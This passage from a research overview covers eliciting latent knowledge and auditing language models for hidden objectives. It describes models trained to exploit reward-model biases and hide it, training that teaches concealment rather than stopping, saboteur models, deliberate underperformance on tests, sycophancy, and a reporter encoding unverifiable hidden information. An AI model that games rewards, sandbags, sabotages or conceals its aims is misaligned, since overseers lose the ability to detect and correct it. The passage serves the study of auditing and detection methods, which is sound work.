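| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's internal state | A human simulator gives the same answers whenever the images are the same | The reporter picks at random among events that fit the images |
| Reward answers that help another AI with its task | Honest answers contain useful information | The reporter encodes information in answers nobody can check, for instance about the far side of the Moon |
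| Penalise sudden changes of answer | A human simulator changes its answer abruptly once a theft is too fast for the camera | The predictor's own state may change abruptly, as a sentence does when someone adds "not" |
| Train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors | A small update may be enough to keep an honest reporter honest | A predictor may acquire an entirely new way of predicting |
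| Train on increasingly careful human judgements | The reporter may extrapolate to the truth | The reporter may imitate a judge more careful than any in training, but still open to deception |

The prize round produced no solution, but it didn't show that none exists. ARC rejects a method if it can describe any plausible case in which the method fails, and it acknowledges that some of its counterexamples need extra pessimistic assumptions. When it announced the prizes, ARC said that such cases may or may not come up in practice. It also suspected that better data wouldn't be enough and that training would have to depend on the model's internal structure.

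*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no training method that depends only on an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. Feedback can depend only on what the developers observe. An agent that predicts the evaluation does as well as possible under any such feedback, so performance gives the developers no reason to prefer an honest agent. The theorem gives no estimate of how often training would produce a dishonest agent.

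### Experiments on eliciting knowledge

Models often have knowledge that their answers don't express. Harris and colleagues cite evidence that language models can estimate whether their answers are right, and that their internal activity can indicate whether a statement is true even when the text is misleading. They also cite experiments in which a strong model learned from a weaker model's answers and avoided some, but not all, of its errors.

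However, researchers need to know the right answers to score such a method, so these results come from questions that people can check. A human simulator would succeed on those questions too if the checks were easy enough. Even on these questions the results are mixed, and the detector that Wen and colleagues tried on misleading programs failed.

The addition experiment by Harris and colleagues was partly an attempt at elicitation, based on an idea similar to training on increasingly careful judges. In training, the model was given descriptions of evaluators with suggestibility scores from 0.5 to 1.5. The researchers then described an evaluator with a score of 0, which the model had never encountered. The model's false-positive rate, which measures how often it accepted a wrong answer from the user, averaged 21.6%, compared with 47.9% for models trained without descriptions. The model stayed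 sycophantic in three of the nine training runs.

This is a modest extrapolation, because the reward already favoured honest answers for every evaluator with a score below 1. The center's objection still applies. A model may learn to imitate whichever judge the prompt describes, and its training includes no example of a judge who can't be fooled.

### A model trained to exploit reward models

Auditors can also look for a pattern across many of a model's answers. To test how well this works, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit biases in reward models and conceal that it was doing so, then asked four teams to investigate it (*Auditing language models for hidden objectives*). Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the training with an open model, Llama 3.3 70B (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*).

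The researchers first trained the model on synthetic documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as scoring answers higher for unnecessary decimal places, film recommendations or chocolate in recipes. They then trained it to prefer answers that used the biases, but left five biases out of this stage. Afterwards the model exploited those five more often too. The documents described these five, but the model had never been rewarded for acting on them, so a reinforced habit of adding decimal places can't explain the result. The model seems to have learned something more general, such as doing whatever reward models are said to score highly. A version trained only to imitate high-scoring answers didn't extend the behaviour in this way.

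*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least one of the four teams that audited the original model failed to uncover its biases, even after tens of hours of work. Researchers also tried two indirect methods, and the model revealed something about the biases in 1.2% of samples when asked to write the user's next message and in 11.4% when asked to continue a third-person text about the assistant.

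Both methods revealed almost nothing about the replica after a final stage trained it not to confess. Training a model against a detector can teach it to hide a behaviour instead of stopping it.

The replica's internal activity was more informative. One pattern appeared both when the model exploited a bias and when it read the documents about biases. But the researchers already knew what to look for, and they didn't test whether the pattern would have helped an auditor without that knowledge.

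Kocher and colleagues offer a method that needs less prior knowledge. They run a model on ordinary text before and after a stage of training, and list the words that the training made more likely. For models with implanted reward-model biases, the list included words related to about a third of the biases. This would give auditors a useful start if they have access to the earlier version of the model.

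### Later audits

The automated investigator in *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* solved the same game in 13% of attempts. It tended to get stuck on its first ideas. Running many copies and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested an automated investigator on 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. The investigator made ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any was right. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which had a second model write many varied openings for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Steering the audited model's internal activity towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%.

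The results depended heavily on how the researchers implanted the behaviour. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that learned from documents describing their behaviour. The tool helped much less with models that learned from examples, and hardly at all when those models also received the stronger training against confession. A model that picks up a bad habit from its ratings learns from something more like examples, so the weaker results probably better indicate how well the tool would work on such a model.

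One of the hidden behaviours was excessive deference to users. The investigator found it in 17 of 64 attempts through ordinary conversation, and in 41 when it could read longer conversations generated by Petri, an automated auditing program. Deference may be hard to see until a user has pushed back a few times.

Human review still adds a lot to automated auditing. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless ones. Petri produced about 2,100 conversations per audit, and a researcher then had two hours to judge the models. He identified all five correctly, whereas the automated summaries and average scores alone revealed only one saboteur. Petri had flagged incriminating conversations from the other two, but these were lost among thousands of others until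 the researcher read the highest-scoring conversations. A rare exploit could disappear from an average in the same way.

None of the saboteurs had learned to hide. Concealment seems to make a large difference. In another game that Kocher and colleagues describe, some models deliberately did badly on certain tests, and the auditors classified only one of five models correctly.

Audits also depend on the model behaving as it would in real use. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave an automated auditor real system prompts, tools and code. Its conversations were then judged more realistic than real ones in 32.8% of comparisons, up from 4.6%. The rate of reward hacking didn't change significantly, which is mildly reassuring about the less realistic audits, though even the improved conversations were usually judged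 less realistic than real ones.

### What each test can and cannot establish

| Test | What a positive result establishes | What a negative result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh ratings of plans the search favours | The approval model mispredicts these raters | The raters may share the model's mistakes |
| Quick ratings compared with better-informed ones | The quick raters missed something | The better-informed raters may have missed it too |
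| Changing what the overseer sees or believes | The plan depends on the overseer's view as well as on the facts | The agent may not have believed the change, or may mislead people out of habit |
| Asking the agent what it knows | There is a specific problem, if the answer can be confirmed | A human simulator also reports that all is well when people would think so |
| Auditing for hidden aims | The model has a behaviour its developers didn't know about | The auditors may have looked in the wrong places, or the model may be concealing it |

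Developers can find out how far to trust a negative result by planting faults. They could add twenty plans like B, C and D to the ones under test and count how many the testers catch. If the testers catch eighteen of them and find nothing wrong with the real plans, similar faults are probably rare among the real plans. If they catch only four, finding nothing wrong with the real plans is weak evidence that such faults are rare. But developers can plant only faults they can think of, so this doesn't measure how well a test would detect the kind of tampering that makes the SmartVault problem hard.
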